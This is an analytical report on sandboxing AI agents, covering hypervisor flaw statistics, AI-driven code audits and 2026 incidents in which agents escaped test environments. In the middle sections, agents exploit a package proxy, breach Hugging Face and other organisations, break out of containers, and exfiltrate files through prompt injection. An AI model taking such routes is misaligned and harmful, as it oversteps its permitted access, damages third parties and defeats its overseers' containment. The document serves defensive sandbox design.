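Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that flawed code was younger on average than code in general, and that in Chromium the gap widened over the years. This is a hopeful sign, because some old parts of a program may mature until people stop finding flaws in them. The researchers doubted that people had merely stopped looking, because they didn't think people searched old code very differently from even older code.

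Fuzzing didn't produce the expected decline either. Modern fuzzers came into wide use on open-source software around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues didn't see the pattern they expected in Linux, where the average age of the memory errors being fixed would rise as fuzzers found old ones and then fall. In 2017 and again in 2019, one researcher reported a batch of flaws that fuzzing had found in the kernel's USB code, and in 2020 a different team found more with a new technique. Code described as "already fuzzed" may still contain many flaws that a new fuzzer would find, even if the old fuzzers would find few.

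### What reviewers miss

Human reviewers also miss flaws, even in small programs. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to examine the same small web application, which had seven known flaws. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a client can't pick the best reviewer just by counting reports.

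In a separate experiment on code review, many developers who had missed a common type of flaw could find it once someone warned them about it. They evidently had the skill to recognize the flaw but weren't looking for it.

Neither experiment involved a hypervisor, and specialist auditors might do better. But the results weaken the argument that a small boundary is safe because somebody can read all of it, since a reviewer can read every line of a short program and still miss flaws.

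### Januscape and sixteen years of scrutiny

Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) is a use-after-free flaw in KVM's C code that dates from 2010 and became public in July 2026. Hyunwoo Kim found it and submitted it to kvmCTF. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the public demonstration only crashes the host, and that the claim of full control over the host depends on an exploit Kim has not released.

One old flaw doesn't prove that people neglected the code. If flaws in Linux survive for 4.7 years on average and their lifetimes follow the usual exponential pattern, about 3% should last at least 16 years, although the pattern fits less well beyond 14 years. The history of this component is more worrying. Developers had already fixed a use-after-free there, but "a similar hole" remained, according to the official description reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53359* (2026), a record from Spain's national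 cybersecurity institute. Kim later reported another flaw in the same component.

KVM had sixteen years of heavy use and expert attention after the flaw appeared, but the flawed component had little of either because most deployments leave guest memory management to the processor's hardware, as SC Media explains.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how badly an average can mislead. Suppose a hypervisor starts with 100 flaws. Ninety are in busy code, where a flaw survives for 2 years on average, and ten are in neglected code, where the average is 40 years. The number left after *t* years is

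$$N(t) = 90\,e^{-t/2} + 10\,e^{-t/40}$$

After 16 years, the expected number of flaws left is 0.03 in the busy code and 6.7 in the neglected code. Reports would have fallen from about 36 in the first year to one every five years, so an observer might reasonably think the flaws were almost gone. Applying the initial average rate of discovery to the whole program would give an estimate of 0.07 remaining flaws, which is too low by a factor of nearly 100.

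An operator therefore needs to know how much scrutiny the code their guests can reach has received. KVM's long record gave false reassurance on hosts with nested virtualization enabled.

At least three other serious KVM flaws became public in 2026. VPN Central's *PoC Released for ITScape Linux Kernel KVM Escape Vulnerability* describes one on Arm processors. Kim's *Zapscape* describes the other flaw in the component where Januscape was found, and Root.cz covers one that affects only AMD hosts.

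| Flaw | Part of KVM | Processors | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) | Emulated interrupt controller | Arm | A guest takes control of the host |
| Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) | Software management of guest memory | Intel and AMD | A guest crashes the host; full control claimed |
| Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) | Software management of guest memory | Intel and AMD | A guest takes control of the host |
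| CVE-2026-99312 | Nested virtualization | AMD | A guest reads and changes the host's memory |

All four are use-after-free errors in C, a type that safe Rust prevents. Flaws of this kind can stay in the code for years before anyone finds them, so these four don't show that KVM became worse in 2026. One person found at least two of them, so the number of reports in a year can depend heavily on who decides to look.

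### From the fix to the machine

Attackers can still use a known flaw on any machine that lacks the fix. The official record for the Januscape flaw, dated July 4, 2026, describes it as already fixed in Linux. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, gives July 6 as the date of public disclosure. In that post, dated July 11, the fix was still pending for all seven Ubuntu releases listed, from 14.04 to 26.04.

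The patch lag for an Ubuntu host was therefore at least a week, during which anyone could download the code that crashed an unpatched host. Operators then had to install the new kernel and restart. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known real attacks, but advised administrators to check their own vendor's tracker as well as the version number of the main Linux kernel, because a vendor may not yet have shipped a fix that is in the main kernel.

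Delays in installing patches add up over a year. An AMD host with nested virtualization could have been exposed to three of the four KVM flaws. If its operator took 14 days to install each fix, the host would have run with a publicly known flaw for 42 days, or 12% of the year. At 30 days per fix, it would have been 25%.

A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of those. Operators who patch quickly benefit from an audit almost at once, but those who patch slowly may be in more danger than before, because an attacker no longer has to find the flaw.

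### What AI audit costs

Neglected code costs less to examine when an AI agent reads it. In the April 2026 tests, Carlini and colleagues gave each Mythos Preview agent a program's source code in an isolated container and asked it to find a vulnerability. They assigned agents to different files, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws. A final agent checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

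The agents found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's networking code that would let a remote attacker crash the machine. OpenBSD's developers added the flawed feature in 1998, so people missed the flaw for almost the whole period that Ozment and Schechter studied and for two decades afterwards. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

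FFmpeg, a video library, is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. Several hundred runs on it cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws, along with a less serious memory error introduced in 2010 that every fuzzer and reviewer since then had missed.

At the rates assumed earlier ($2,000 a day and 1,000 lines a day), $20,000 would pay a person to read 10,000 lines. Reading all 10 million lines of OpenBSD 2.3 would cost about $20 million. The comparison favors the agents, though, because they concentrated on promising files and Anthropic didn't report how much of the code they read.

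Human experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating in 89% of cases, and a rating within one level in 98%. These figures support the model's severity ratings but don't measure how many flaws it missed. Developers also fixed flaws much more slowly than the model found them, and had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities when Anthropic published these results.

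Microsoft and CISA have also reported flaws found by AI tools, but gave fewer figures on costs. According to the Ubuntu blog that carries Arnold's post, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program curl, planned a release in October 2026 to address 22 known flaws. That is a large number for a program that experts have examined since the 1990s, whatever tools people used to find the flaws.

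### Who gains from cheap searching?

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic expect defenders to benefit most from AI models in the end. When fuzzers were new, people worried that they would help attackers. They did, but fuzzers are now a routine part of defence. The researchers expect developers to use AI models in the same way, to fix flaws before new code ships, although they warn that the transition "may be tumultuous".

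If flaws are limited in number, examination should use them up sooner in a small program. A budget of $20,000 comes to 40 cents for each line of Firecracker and about 1.4 cents for each line of QEMU. Firecracker's developers could search their code many times for the cost of searching QEMU once.

Rescorla's results and Spring's argument that undiscovered flaws are effectively unlimited give less reason for optimism. Attackers can buy the same searches, and $20,000 is only 8% of kvmCTF's top reward. They can also read each change to KVM or Firecracker as soon as the developers publish it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted by SC Media, expects AI tools to reach every neglected part of old codebases at once and, over the next 12 to 18 months, to expose more flaws that are 10 or 15 years old.

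Cheap searching also removes part of the advantage of small programs. One team could read all of Firecracker but not all of QEMU, whereas attackers and defenders can now pay for a search of every file in both. Attackers' limited time therefore no longer protects the obscure parts of a large program. Small programs still have fewer places for flaws, but they are no longer unusual in that defenders can examine all of their code.

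The two views are easier to reconcile if new flaws keep arriving. Let *a* be the number of flaws that developers add each year and $\tau$ the average time a flaw survives, in years. If both stay constant, the number of flaws in the program settles at

$$N = a\tau$$

Suppose developers add 10 flaws a year to a large VMM and one flaw every two years to a small VMM that changes slowly. If flaws survived 4.8 years on average, as they do in QEMU, the large VMM would have an average of 48 flaws at any time and the small one 2.4. If defenders used AI to cut survival to six months, those averages would fall to 5 and 0.25. The small VMM's chance of having no flaws would rise from 9% to 78%, while the large one's would still be under 1%.

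The pessimists are right that flaws would never run out while developers kept adding code, but easier searching would still make a small, stable boundary much safer. This assumes that defenders find most flaws first. If attackers' searches speed up by the same factor as defenders', attackers will still find the same share of flaws first.

Faster searching also makes patch lag more important. A patch lag of 30 days adds less than 2% to the time an attacker has if the flaw went unfound for 4.8 years, but about 16% if it went unfound for six months.

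### A test with equal effort

Repeated audits could show which view is closer to the truth, provided each one used the same amount of effort. Auditors would take one version of a program and search it with a fixed model and budget. They would count the confirmed flaws, fix them without making other changes, and then search again. If every round finds the same share *p* of the flaws that remain, the first two rounds find

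$$n_1 = pN, \qquad n_2 = p(1-p)N$$

and solving for the original number of flaws gives

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1^2}{n_1 - n_2}$$

If the first round found 20 flaws and the second found 10, the estimated total would be 40, with 10 remaining. If the second round found 19 instead, the estimate would be 400, with 361 remaining. We would expect a result like the latter if the supply of flaws were practically inexhaustible. As with capture-recapture, flaws that are hard to find would make the estimate too low.

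The auditors would then need to repeat the test with a better tool. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, once each, and grades the worst crash each model can cause. In the two mildest grades, two earlier models each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes, and Mythos Preview produced 595. Developers who had run the older models until those models found nothing more would probably still have had many flaws to fix. A falling yield from one tool shows only that the tool is running out of flaws it can find. A yield that kept falling as better tools arrived would be much stronger evidence that few flaws remained in the program.

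The complexity of the flaws is informative too. Christey (2006) proposed in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity* that software be judged by how extensively people had audited it, who they were, and how complex the remaining flaws were. A program whose auditors now find only complex flaws is probably in better condition than one whose auditors still find simple ones, even if both have the same number of reports.

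The test would work better for QEMU or KVM than for Firecracker. If a small VMM has only one or two flaws, a fall from two findings to one could easily be luck, so its developers would have to rely on several clean audits with different tools. Anthropic's OpenBSD figures come from a single campaign, so they can't show whether another thousand runs would find several dozen more flaws or almost none. Repeating the campaign after the first set of fixes would cost about $20,000.

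## What failed when AI agents left their sandboxes

In the incidents that companies and researchers disclosed in 2026, AI agents got out of their sandboxes by routes other than the hypervisor. Repeated audits of QEMU or KVM would help contain agents only if they escaped through the hypervisor. Some engineers therefore doubt that the quality of boundary software determines whether agents escape, and would rather work on configuration.

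Different parts failed in different cases. In some it was a kernel, which could be improved by less code, a safer language or more auditing. In others the software worked as configured, but its operator had configured it wrongly. The largest incident began with a service that the agents had permission to use.

### Services that agents had permission to use

A coding agent needs software packages, but direct access to public registries gives it a route to the rest of the internet. OpenAI instead gave the agents in its research containers a package proxy, a server that fetches packages for machines without their own internet access. The company used JFrog's Artifactory as the proxy.

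In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained administrator rights on at least one of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

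Artifactory belonged to the TCB, because the agents stayed offline only as long as it worked correctly. A line count of the hypervisor and VMM would have left it out. Artifactory is written mainly in Java, a memory-safe language. OpenAI describes at least four flaws in it that agents exploited between May and July, and none appears to be a memory error. They were mistakes in how Artifactory handled requests, credentials and package data, so a Rust version could have had all of them.

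Less code would have been more likely to help. One of the flaws was in an old function for renewing credentials, and another was in the code for Ruby packages. A proxy that only served a fixed set of approved packages might have needed neither piece of code.

It is less clear how much audit would have been enough. Agents had already taken over Artifactory once, in late June. OpenAI discovered this on July 5, blocked the vulnerable functions it knew about, and brought a rebuilt server online early on July 6. Agents reached the internet again less than two days later. The fixes had evidently left other flaws that the same agents could find. OpenAI has since used its own models to search its critical infrastructure for flaws. It would have been sensible to test Artifactory this way before the agents attacked it.

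A faster response might have prevented the breach, even without changes to the software. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced it to the hacking test but advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had a smaller failure of the same type. Cowork uses a virtual machine on the user's computer to run the code that Claude writes. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported in January that a malicious document could make the agent send a user's files to somebody else's Anthropic account. The proxy that limited outgoing traffic let the files through because they were going to Anthropic's servers, which Cowork has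 to contact to work.

Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". The proxy checked where data was going but not whose account would receive it. Its designers had intended this, so a reviewer who compared the code with its specification would have found nothing wrong, and a formal proof would also have missed the flaw. To find it, an auditor would have had to ask what a hostile guest could do at each permitted address. Less code would not have helped either, because Anthropic fixed the problem by adding a second proxy that accepts only requests with the session's own credentials.

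### Configuration mistakes

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organizations during hacking exercises. The exercises ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that tests AI models. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines had internet access, although the models had been told there was none.

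The agents didn't have to break any boundary software, so better software would have made no difference. Somebody could have found the mistake by trying to contact an outside address from inside the test environment. Anthropic lists a check of all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. This check is also an audit, but it covers a particular installation and must be repeated whenever that installation changes.

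An agent can also do damage when the network settings contain no mistake. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving a malicious prompt to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concludes that only limiting which files the agent could access and which destinations it could reach would reliably have stopped this.

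The second Cowork case involved both a configuration mistake and a kernel flaw. In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that an agent in Cowork's local virtual machine could read and change files all over the user's Mac. The Hacker News reports that the host had shared its entire file system with the virtual machine, with write access, and relied on the guest kernel to keep the agent out of most of it. A flaw in that kernel let the agent become the guest's administrator, which gave it access to everything the host had shared. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes the flaw as a memory error in Linux's code for controlling network traffic.

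Sharing the whole file system made the guest kernel part of the TCB, which it normally isn't. Suppose the guest kernel has 800,000 lines in use, the agent can reach a quarter of them, and there are 0.01 flaws per thousand lines, as in the earlier calculations. This one setting would then add 2 expected flaws to the boundary, more than doubling the first section's figure of 1.65 for a whole Firecracker boundary.

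According to Anthropic, the first version of Cowork gave the guest narrower access, limited to the user's chosen workspace and a settings folder. The Hacker News reports that Accomplish AI estimates about 500,000 people were running local sessions on Macs. Anthropic closed the report without a fix. The latest version runs code in the cloud by default, but anyone who still runs it locally remains exposed.

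A smaller guest kernel without the unneeded network feature would have removed this particular flaw, and a kernel in safe Rust would probably have prevented it. But Oren Yomtov, who led the research, expects there will nearly always be another unpatched flaw of this type in a given guest. His company recommends sharing only the folders the user has connected. This is the better fix because even an agent with full control of the guest would gain no extra files.

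Even a perfect hypervisor would isolate only part of Cowork. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the main program runs directly on the user's computer, where it reads and writes files in connected folders and fetches web pages. The application's own permission checks restrict those actions. The virtual machine confines only shell commands and the code that Claude writes.

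### Where a kernel or container did fail

On July 9, two of OpenAI's agents independently got out of their test container and gained administrator rights in the virtual machine around it. OpenAI doesn't say whether a kernel flaw or a setting let them out. The second agent then tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it until it went through Artifactory.

On July 19, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container running Artifactory and take over the host machine. From there they got into other parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, though this did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach. More auditing of the kernel would not have helped, because the flaw was already known, but installing the patch would have. A separate guest kernel would probably have helped too.

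OpenAI then required a microVM for all workloads in this research environment. It also initially blocked the workloads' outbound network access, and later removed Artifactory from the environment. The company evidently concluded that both the boundary and the services behind it had been too weak.

Flaws also keep turning up in the software around microVMs. Docker Sandboxes is a product that runs agents in microVMs, and public records for 2026 include at least four flaws in it:

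- OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) records that its list of permitted destinations did not cover name lookups, which could carry data out.
- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) describes a host folder that stayed writable after the operator had shared it as read-only.
- A listing on stack.watch from September gives a severity of 8.7 out of 10 to an error in the relay between guest and host programs. It could connect a guest to host services outside the shared workspace.
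- The same site rates a flaw in file sharing on Macs at 9.4.

There is no sign that an agent has used any of these. All four are logic errors outside the hypervisor, much like the file-sharing flaws in Kata Containers.

### Would less code, a safer language or more audit have helped?

| Case | What failed | Less code | Memory-safe language | More audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internet access, July 2026 | A permitted service, Artifactory | Probably, in Artifactory | No, it was already mainly Java | Probably, of Artifactory |
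| OpenAI: virtual machine around a test container, July 9 | The container; cause not published | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI: machine beneath Artifactory, July 19 | The host kernel | Possibly, in the host kernel | Only if the flaw was a memory error | No, the flaw was already public |
| Anthropic: hacking exercises, from April 2026 | Configuration | No | No | Yes, of the network settings |
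| Cowork: permitted domain, January 2026 | A permitted service and the proxy's rules | No, the fix added code | No | Yes, of the proxy's rules |
| Cowork: local virtual machine, July 2026 | Configuration and the guest kernel | Yes, in the guest kernel | Probably, in the guest kernel | Yes, of the file-sharing settings |
| Docker Sandboxes: reported flaws, 2026 | Software around the microVM | Possibly, in file sharing and the relay | No | Yes, of the same parts |

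A smaller, safer or better-examined hypervisor would not clearly have changed the result in any row. A memory-safe language might have helped in two cases, both involving code in a Linux kernel. More auditing would have helped most often, but mainly auditing of proxies, network settings and shared folders, which a VMM audit normally leaves out. The Next Web also reports that researchers got out of the sandboxes of three coding agents, Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI, without breaking the sandboxes themselves. The record so far supports the view that configuration matters most.

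### Exits that agents didn't need

These cases are much weaker evidence that hypervisors are strong because, as with gVisor's good record at Anthropic, there were easier ways out. OpenAI's agents were trying to find answers to test questions online, so they needed a network connection, and control of the host was useful only if it led to one. Of the tasks they discussed among themselves, 93% were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no model has ever solved.

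OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights inside one customer's container on Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal says its own isolation held, but the container could already reach the internet, so the agents had little reason to test that isolation.

Other evidence suggests that agents could escape by harder routes if they had to. In March 2026, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that agents could exploit common container misconfigurations but not the hardest kernel-level flaws in their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench. A newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, soon solved every task at least once. The tasks didn't include hypervisors, but Calif's *MAD Bugs* reports that a Claude model found a guest-to-host flaw in QEMU when researchers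 asked for one, and the agent in Trail of Bits' August test escaped from a QEMU/KVM virtual machine.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how easily the record could hide a weak hypervisor. Suppose an agent first tries the services it can reach and succeeds 80% of the time. If that fails, it looks for a configuration mistake and succeeds half the time. Only then does it attack the hypervisor, with a 30% chance of success. The chance that it gets out is

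$$1 - 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 93\%$$

but it gets out through the hypervisor only 3% of the time. In six escapes, there would be an 82% chance of seeing none through the hypervisor, even though the hypervisor would fail in three attacks out of ten.

The same numbers show when a better hypervisor is worth having:

| | Hypervisor fails in 30% of attacks | Hypervisor fails in 3% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
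| Services fail 80% of the time, configuration 50% | 93% chance of getting out | 90% |
| Services and configuration each fail 5% of the time | 37% | 12% |

When services and settings are weak, making the hypervisor ten times harder to break hardly changes the risk of escape. Once the operator has fixed them, nearly three-quarters of the remaining escapes go through the weaker hypervisor, so the same improvement removes about two-thirds of the remaining risk. The calculation treats the three escape routes as independent, which is generous, since an operator who misconfigures the network may also be slow to patch the kernel.

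The record also includes only incidents that somebody noticed. Anthropic found its incidents months after the first one, and only because it went looking. The two affected organizations it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. An escape through a hypervisor could likewise go unnoticed and so be missing from the table.

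## Choosing and layering boundaries for AI agents

Some engineers conclude that nobody should trust a single boundary, however small, memory-safe or well examined its code is. They argue partly that an operator can't know the code's flaw density. In the earlier comparison of VMMs, Firecracker's chance of having no reachable flaw ranged from 95% to under 1%, depending on an assumption nobody can check. An agent can also search for flaws for hours inexpensively, and the run that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD cost under $50. Boundaries can also fail for reasons unrelated to their code, such as the network settings that let Claude models reach real companies.

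This is a good argument for several layers, but the evidence about code still matters because most extra layers are software too, and an operator has to judge which ones are worth having.

### Leaks through the processor

Processor leakage is the main failure that a smaller codebase, a safer language and more software audits don't prevent. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* illustrates side channels with a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. The program never outputs the password, but it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly, so an observer can work out the password by timing repeated guesses.

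Processors can leak in a similar way. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts the work early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the result, but traces can remain in its caches, the small, fast memories inside the chip. Spectre and Meltdown, made public in January 2018, showed that one program could use these traces to recover another program's data. More leaks have followed, including VMScape, a Spectre-type leak that researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025. It let a guest read memory belonging to QEMU on the host.

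A VMM can leak like this even if its code has no mistakes, because the fault is in how the processor runs the code. A proof that the code is correct doesn't help unless its model of the machine includes timing. The guest can only read data this way, not change it, but the data might include a key to another system.

AWS prevents leaks between the virtual machines it rents out, called EC2 instances, mainly by not sharing hardware. On most instance types, each processor core serves a single instance for as long as that instance runs. Cheaper "burstable" instances may take turns on a core, and the hypervisor clears what the previous one left behind. Some instances still share the processor's largest cache, and a customer worried about that can pay for a whole physical server.

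Hypervisor design can also limit a leak. AWS says an Intel flaw called L1 Terminal Fault did not affect its Nitro hypervisor, because Nitro keeps customers' memory out of its own address space.

AWS's protection applies between its own customers. A company that rents one instance and runs a hundred clients' agents on it counts as a single customer, so the company must itself decide which agents may share a core.

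### What a second layer adds

Suppose an attacker can breach each of two layers with probability 0.1. If the layers fail independently, the chance of breaching both is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

Now suppose that a tenth of first-layer breaches come from a fault that both layers share. The second layer then fails as well in those cases, and in the rest it fails with its usual probability of 0.1:

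$$0.1 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1) = 0.019$$

The risk has nearly doubled, and the shared fault causes just over half of it. Even a second layer that was perfect in every other respect would leave a risk of 0.01. If the shared fault also opens a third layer, adding that layer helps much less than it would if the layers were independent:

| Share of first-layer breaches due to a common fault | Chance of breaching two layers | Chance of breaching three layers |
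|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| One tenth | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| Half | 0.055 | 0.051 |

Running gVisor inside a virtual machine is a realistic example of layers that share some code. To escape, the agent has to get past gVisor's Sentry and then the VMM, which have little code in common. But the Sentry runs on the guest's Linux kernel and the VMM on the host's, and an operator may well use the same version for both, so one Linux flaw might help an attacker at both stages. However many layers surround the agent, packets that leave the machine usually go through the host's network code, where PwnEscape was. Both layers also run on the same processor, so a leak through it could get past both.

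Operators can also make the same mistake in more than one layer. If one team patches both kernels, both will probably be out of date at the same time.

### What extra layers cost

AWS's Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents on Macs, shows how controlling an agent's actions can require more trusted code. It combines the operating system's own sandbox with rules about what the agent may do, and these rules can take into account what it has already done. For example, a rule could block web requests after the agent reads a customer's file. Marc Brooker, who also worked on Firecracker, says in Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) that enforcing such rules adds interpreters and network code to the TCB, and that "more code means more opportunity for bugs".

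The risk from new code depends on where it sits. If an agent can attack the new layer only after breaching an existing one, flaws in the new layer can't make escape easier than before. But many agent sandboxes also add programs with their own privileges, such as a proxy that holds keys or has an internet connection. A flaw in one of these programs can open a new escape route, as a flaw in OpenAI's package proxy did.

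Extra layers can also make agents slower. Anthropic estimates that gVisor barely slows pure computation but makes simple system calls about twice as slow. Programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. A coding agent that installs packages with thousands of small files may come close to that worst case.

Startup times vary more with the service than with the VMM. Firecracker can boot a guest in under 125 milliseconds. The hosting company Fly.io gives each coding agent a Firecracker machine, but quotes startup times of one to twelve seconds in Techzine's *Fly.io puts AI agents in VMs, not containers*. Google keeps a pool of sandboxes ready, which cuts the wait to less than a second, 90% less than a cold start, according to Techzine's *Google introduces Agent Sandbox for Kubernetes*.

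### What operators use in late 2026

In November 2026, AWS announced Nitro Sandboxes, which give a container, or a group of containers that run together, its own small virtual machine and kernel. These machines run beside the customer's main EC2 instance, not inside it, so the Nitro hypervisor separates them directly (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM*). An "isolated" mode protects the host and its neighbors from a hostile sandbox, and a "confidential" mode also protects the sandbox from the host's administrators.

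Vaughan-Nichols thinks users can trust the service because Nitro has had almost a decade of production use. That is a fair reason to trust the hypervisor, but the code that creates and manages the sandboxes is new. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists several drawbacks, including that the sandboxes can't use a graphics processor directly and get only half the computing power on processors that run two threads per core. Presumably AWS leaves one thread idle to prevent leaks.

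AWS also sells Lambda MicroVMs, launched in June 2026. According to InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* (2026), each user session or agent gets a Firecracker machine for up to eight hours. These machines have public internet access by default, so unless the operator changes that, an agent can send data anywhere despite the strong boundary around it. Akamai, by contrast, runs the code that agents write inside two nested sandboxes and blocks outgoing connections unless the customer permits them.

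Google builds its Agent Sandbox on gVisor, with support for Kata Containers. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* warns that gVisor can't protect against every flaw in Nvidia's graphics drivers, and advises customers not to let sandboxes take turns on one graphics processor. AWS created Firecracker, which runs microVMs, but it also publishes a design for running agents in gVisor.

### Keeping the supervisor out of the agent's reach

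Several newer designs focus on protecting the supervisor, the program that decides what the agent may do. *Tracekit Box* (2026), by Ghosh, describes an open-source system that runs each job in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. The agent can reach the outside only through a few channels to a host program, which sends each request to a separate signing program for approval and recording. The agent holds placeholders instead of keys, and the host program inserts the real key only in requests to approved destinations. When the job ends, the host checks the agent's changes file by file before applying them.

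Removing the network card closes routes that a filter might miss. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report from OpenAI that one of its research agents had reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, which the network filter didn't cover. The guest in Tracekit Box can't make name lookups. Working without the card requires about 25,600 lines of Go, half as many lines as Firecracker had in 2020. The developers fixed all nine findings from fuzzing that code. The first version also runs Firecracker without the jailer and keeps the signing program on the same host, so an agent that took over the host could probably take over the signing program too.

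Airlock (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a research prototype from Imperial College London and Microsoft, addresses that weakness. It puts the agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another. Both are confidential virtual machines, which means the processor and its firmware protect their memory even from the host. The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk, only a socket device and a file-system device that the supervisor's machine serves.

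An agent that took control of its own kernel would still have to send every file and network request through the supervisor. If it reached the network some other way, it wouldn't have the user's keys. If it broke into the supervisor's machine, earlier entries in the audit log should survive, because Airlock also anchors them in an outside ledger.

With Airlock, these guarantees don't depend on the host's kernel or hypervisor. However, its TCB still includes the processor, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine, including a complete kernel. The file-system device is also a risk because it has to interpret the agent's file requests, which is the kind of work that went wrong in Kata Containers and that Firecracker's designers avoided. A flaw there should expose only the supervisor's machine, not the whole host.

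Abdollahi and colleagues tested their prototype on a development board. File-system performance and small-message delay worsened by less than 15%, but network throughput fell by 51% to 70%. The prototype needs Arm's confidential computing technology, and moving it to AMD or Intel processors would require those companies' cooperation. It reduces some opportunities for hidden communication with the host, but the researchers don't claim that it stops all timing leaks.

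A third option is to enforce the rules on separate hardware. Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* (2026) describes a product that gives each run a microVM and keeps the real keys outside it. Its maker is adding an Nvidia network processor to monitor the agent's traffic from outside the host. The companies say this would stop an agent even after it escaped its sandbox. They have published no test of that claim, but a separate processor should share fewer faults with the host than another program on the same machine would.

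### Which evidence matters for which use

An operator who has to choose among these designs can't give every kind of evidence equal weight. The right priorities depend on what an escape would expose and how hard the agent is likely to try:

| Evidence | Personal coding assistant | Service for many customers' agents | Laboratory hacking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable code | Some weight, mainly for shared folders | Most weight | High weight, including every proxy |
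| Amount of unsafe code | Little weight | Shows auditors where to start | Shows auditors where to start |
| Scope and date of audits | Little weight | High weight | Most weight |
| Patch lag | Most weight | High weight | High weight, but no help with undiscovered flaws |
| Proof | Little weight | High weight for the code between customers | Some weight, if no unproved service offers an easier way out |

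### A coding assistant on one person's computer

An individual developer can't commission an audit or measure reachable code, but can install updates promptly. Whether the developer needs a virtual machine is less clear. Anthropic says its lightweight sandbox, which shares the computer's kernel, is easy to set up and a significant improvement for many single developers. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* argues that recent kernel flaws make a shared kernel too weak, and shows how to start a container as a microVM by adding one option to the usual command.

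The microVM is the better choice for an agent that runs unattended, but it needs careful configuration. Fedora Magazine warns that the default memory is too small and that the machine starts as administrator regardless of the container's settings.

Limits on what the agent can access probably matter more here than the boundary itself. Fedora Magazine's main worry is an agent that uses the developer's own access to explore a company's production servers. An agent with the developer's keys can do this without escaping the sandbox. The developer should therefore share only one project folder and keep credentials out of it. Anthropic points out that even read-only access to a code folder can expose passwords and keys in configuration files. These precautions also mean the developer loses much less if the sandbox fails.

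### A service running many customers' agents

In a shared service, an escape can expose every customer on the host, and the operator has to assume that some customers are hostile. When choosing a boundary, the operator should give the most weight to how much code a customer can reach, measured on the version and configuration in use. A formal proof is valuable if it covers the code that keeps customers apart, as the proof for AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine partly does.

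The operator also needs to check that an audit covered the relevant threat. AWS emphasizes that Nitro prevents AWS staff from accessing customers' data. An audit could confirm that without testing whether one customer's agent could attack another's.

Short-lived machines can prevent an agent from completing a long attack. If the attack takes twenty hours of work and each machine lasts eight, the agent can't finish unless it can save its progress somewhere its next session can read. Fly.io's machines keep their storage permanently so that agents can resume their work, but this removes that protection.

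Short sessions can also reduce patch lag. If no session lasts more than eight hours, the operator can stop sending new work to a server, wait for the last session to end, and restart it with a corrected kernel the same day without interrupting anyone. With long-running guests, the operator has to interrupt customers, move their machines or postpone the patch.

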